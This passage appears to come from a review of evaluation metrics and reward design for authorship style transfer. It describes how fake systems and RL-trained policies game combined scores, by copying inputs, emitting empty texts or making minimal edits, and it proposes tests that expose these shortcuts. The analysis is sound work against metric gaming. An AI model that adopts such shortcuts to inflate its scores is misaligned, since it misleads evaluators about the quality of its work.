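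A single overall score can reward a shortcut if each metric is averaged over the test set before the metrics are combined. To show this, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a system that does no style transfer. On a formality task, it copies its input 40% of the time and otherwise returns a random sentence in the target style. They averaged style accuracy, similarity of meaning and fluency over the whole test set, then took the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the three averages. The fake system scored 58.9, ahead of two leading systems of the time at 58.7 and 58.5. On a Shakespeare task, it beat one of the two.

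Their remedy is to multiply the scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average over sentences of (style × similarity × fluency)

Each sentence scores 0 or 1 for style and 0 or 1 for fluency, so a copied sentence usually gets zero for style and therefore zero overall. The fake system fell to 7.3, while the two leading systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. The fake system looks balanced only on average, so this is again the difference between scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed reported a score combined sentence by sentence.

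### Away, toward and joint

A classifier's yes-or-no verdict on style works like a threshold, so it gives no credit for partial movement. Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, needed a graded measure for a harder task, which is to imitate an ordinary Reddit user from 16 posts. They use a network that turns a set of posts into an embedding representing the author. If θ(x, y) is the angle between the embeddings of x and y, their two style measures simplify to

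away = min(θ(source, output) / θ(source, target), 1)

toward = max(1 − θ(output, target) / θ(source, target), 0)

"Away" measures how far the rewrite has moved from the source author, and "toward" measures how much closer it has moved to the target author. Both are shares of the distance between the two authors. An unchanged copy of the source text scores 0 on both.

A third measure, sim, comes from a model that judges whether two texts imply each other, known as the mutual implication score (MIS). Patel and colleagues rescale it so that a copy scores 1 and the target author's own posts score 0. The overall score is a geometric mean, which is zero if any part is zero:

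joint = √(√(away × toward) × sim)

The table shows results for authors who all post about college football. STYLL, the paper's own method, prompts a language model with the target author's posts.

| System | Away | Toward | Sim | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source post | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy a target author's post | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
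| Change only the end punctuation | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| STYLL | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The away and toward values are most informative together. If both are near zero, the text has hardly moved. If away is high and toward is low, as with the neutral paraphrase, the text has moved a long way in a direction other than the target's.

The joint score detects exact copying but still gives relatively high scores to small changes. Changing only the end punctuation earns almost half of STYLL's score. If a rewrite keeps its meaning and covers a share q of the distance in exactly the right direction, its joint score is √q, so covering 5% of the distance earns 0.22 (calculated for this reference). Toward also can't distinguish a copy from a rewrite that moves in the right direction but twice as far as the target. Both are as far from the target as the source was, so both score 0. Away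 separates them because it is 1 for the rewrite that overshoots.

The fake system's trick may still partly work, because the embedding covers all 16 posts at once. Suppose a system copied eight posts and replaced the other eight with the target author's own. If the combined embedding fell halfway between the two authors, away, toward and sim would all be 0.5, and so would the joint score, which is higher than the score of any system in the paper's main comparison. Patel and colleagues tested each kind of copying separately but didn't test a mix.

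### Training on the score that judges the result

Once a measure becomes a reward, a policy can exploit whatever it leaves out. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, trained a system called ASTRAPOP to raise a text's similarity to the target author's style and lower its similarity to the source author's. In early experiments, these two rewards sometimes produced models that wrote only empty or very short texts. A penalty for changing the length addressed this, though the reward still had no term for meaning. (The paper's printed formulas for toward and away are the reverse of Patel and colleagues'.)

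Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, include meaning in the reward. They start with ten adapters, small sets of extra weights for a language model, each trained to write like one well-known author. For a new author, GRPO learns how strongly to apply the four most relevant adapters at each of the model's 32 layers. It therefore adjusts only 128 numbers, and the reward is

R = √(toward × MIS)

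This is also their main evaluation score, so a good result might only mean that the model has learned the quirks of its two scorers. As a check, they scored the outputs again with a style encoder that they built from scratch and with SBERT, a common measure of similarity in meaning. Neither was used in training.

| System | Toward, AuthorMix's training scorer | Joint, training scorers | Toward, held-out scorer | Joint, held-out scorers |
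|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| STYLL | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| ASTRAPOP, trained with DPO | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

AuthorMix has the highest joint score under both pairs of scorers, which is evidence against simple overfitting to the reward. Below first place, the order changes a lot, although Thillainathan and colleagues write that the order of the methods is preserved. STYLL rises from last of the five style-transfer systems to a tie for second.

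The neutral paraphrase is not written to imitate any author, but its held-out joint score is 0.39, the same as GPT-5.1's. AuthorMix's 0.50 is therefore less impressive than it would be if text with no target style scored close to zero.

Human ratings support the meaning scorer, MIS, better than the style scorer, toward. Ratings of meaning correlated with MIS (0.47), but ratings of style had no significant correlation with toward (0.10). The raters also agreed little with each other about style, so the weak correlation could be due to the scorer, the raters or both. Patel and colleagues had a similar difficulty, as their human judges agreed with the embedding about as much as with one another (0.24 and 0.23, adjusted for chance).

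### One model trained under three rewards

Thillainathan and colleagues also trained the same model on each half of the reward alone and tested the resulting models on 20 pairs of source and target authors.

| Reward | Toward | MIS | Held-out toward | SBERT | Held-out joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward only | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| MIS only | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
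| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The model trained on meaning alone learned to return nearly the same text, as expected. More surprisingly, the model trained on the combined reward beat each single-reward model on the measure that model was trained on. The paper's suggested explanation for style is that, without the meaning term, the policy explores degenerate rewrites, which hurt its style score too. But the combined and style-only models score about the same on style under the held-out scorer. The MIS result is also odd, because the meaning-only model's near-copies should score close to 1. With only 20 pairs, small differences deserve little weight.

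Rewarding style alone did not lead to empty texts here, as it sometimes had with ASTRAPOP. A plausible reason is that AuthorMix can adjust only 128 numbers and its adapters had already learned to restate their input, so it has few ways to drop the content. The reverse comparison is consistent with this. When AuthorMix's reward was used to train ASTRAPOP's own weights, the output moved about as far towards the target style (0.17) but preserved much less meaning (an MIS of 0.62 against 0.83). ASTRAPOP also works from a neutral paraphrase, which loses some meaning before the policy begins. The shortcut a policy learns therefore depends on what training can change as well as on the reward.

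Chang and colleagues' comparison is closer to numerical targets because they trained one model on the full squared distance and on each of its two components. Neither experiment includes a cosine reward, a threshold reward or a sign test.

### Copying with numerical targets

Chang and colleagues' results also show why a copy rate should be used with other measures. Before training, their model copied the source text in 135 of 1,024 prompts (13.2%), and BLEU between source and rewrite, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, was 0.864. After training on squared distance, the copying disappeared and BLEU fell to 0.529. If the copied texts had a BLEU of 1, the others still averaged 0.84 before training, so many of the texts the model didn't copy must have been light edits, which the copy rate did not count.

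A badly damaged text also has low overlap, so low overlap is not a goal in itself. But overlap and the copy rate help in interpreting orthogonality, because copying can make orthogonality look better than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by computing orthogonality only for texts that changed and reporting the copy rate next to it.

### A test set for numerical targets

The following measures, taken together, separate the main shortcuts:

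- **Slope:** for each attribute, how much the achieved change rises per unit of requested change.
- **Slope for increases only:** the same calculation without the requests for a decrease.
- **Length ratio:** the average length of the achieved change divided by that of the requested change.
- **Sign agreement:** the share of requested attributes that moved the right way.
- **Unrequested movement:** the average size of the change in attributes that should have stayed the same.
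- **Copy rate:** the share of texts returned unchanged.

The table gives the expected readings for six simple policies, calculated for this reference. Each request changes three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7, with sizes spread evenly and both directions equally likely. The hedging policy picks the right sign 70% of the time and makes changes 40% as large as requested, the size that minimizes expected squared distance at that accuracy. None of the six policies changes unrequested attributes.

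| Policy | Slope | Slope, increases only | Length ratio | Correct signs | Copy rate | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Barely moving (5% of the request) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Sign-only (fixed step of 0.4) | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Overshooting (150% of the request) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
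| Hedging | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 70% | 0% | 16% |
| Copying half the texts, otherwise exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sign-only matching is the easiest shortcut to miss. Its ordinary slope of 0.84 looks like a mild shortfall because most of the slope comes from the difference between increases and decreases. Among increases alone, the slope drops to zero because the policy makes the same change whatever the target amount.

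A cosine reward permits a policy to get the proportions right but always move the same distance. With several attributes per request, such a policy's slope for increases is above zero, because attributes with a larger share of the request get a larger share of the movement. Detecting it requires also checking the total length of its changes, which does not rise with the length of the request.

Sign agreement distinguishes a policy that hedges from one that barely moves, provided the scorer is precise. If a policy changes an attribute by 0.02 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02, the measured change will have the wrong sign 16% of the time. Averaging repeated scores makes these sign errors less frequent. Under plain distance, the same uncertain policy would make the full change, with a slope of 0.40 and a length ratio of 1.

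### Requests that give away the answer

The choice of requests can also make a useless policy look good. A text that already scores 0.9 for formality has little room to become more formal, so most feasible requests are for less formality. Suppose source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and requests follow Chang and colleagues' rule, which keeps every target inside the scale. A policy that ignores the request and always moves the attribute to 0.5 gets the sign of the change right 80% of the time and has a slope of 0.54 (calculated for this reference).

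The remedy is to give each text many different requests and compare results within the same text. This policy would then have a slope of zero. Chang and colleagues' main test set allows this comparison because it has 32 requests per text. They also fitted a regression to rewrites by Llama3.1-8B, accounting for both the source text and the request, and examined which attributes still moved together in the residuals. Several pairs of attributes that were positively correlated in the source texts were negatively correlated in the residuals, so the model's side effects did not simply mirror those texts.

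For unrequested movement, the absolute size is safer than orthogonality, which a policy can lower just by making larger requested changes.

Held-out scorers matter even when the training scorer is a fixed formula. When Chang and colleagues' trained model added casual filler to a news text, the text's formality fell by 17.3 points on the part-of-speech formula, as adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. A second scorer or a human reader would have to confirm that the text had become less formal by a similar amount. Running unchanged texts and neutral paraphrases through every scorer also shows what score a policy can get without following the request.

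### A direct comparison of the rewards

The missing experiment would train copies of one language model checkpoint under distance, cosine, threshold and sign rewards, then run this test on each. It should compare the models at similar divergences from the reference policy rather than at the same beta. It would also need several runs per reward to separate the reward's effect from chance.

Such an experiment could refute the Gaussian model's predictions. Under squared distance, the slope should be below 1 and rise as beta falls. Under the sign test, the slope across requested increases alone should be zero. Under the cosine reward, the total length should not depend on the amount requested. Requests for a single attribute can't distinguish the cosine reward from the sign test, because the policy then only has to get the sign right. Pairs of requests such as (0.6, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.6) can,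 because only a policy that has learned the proportions treats them differently.
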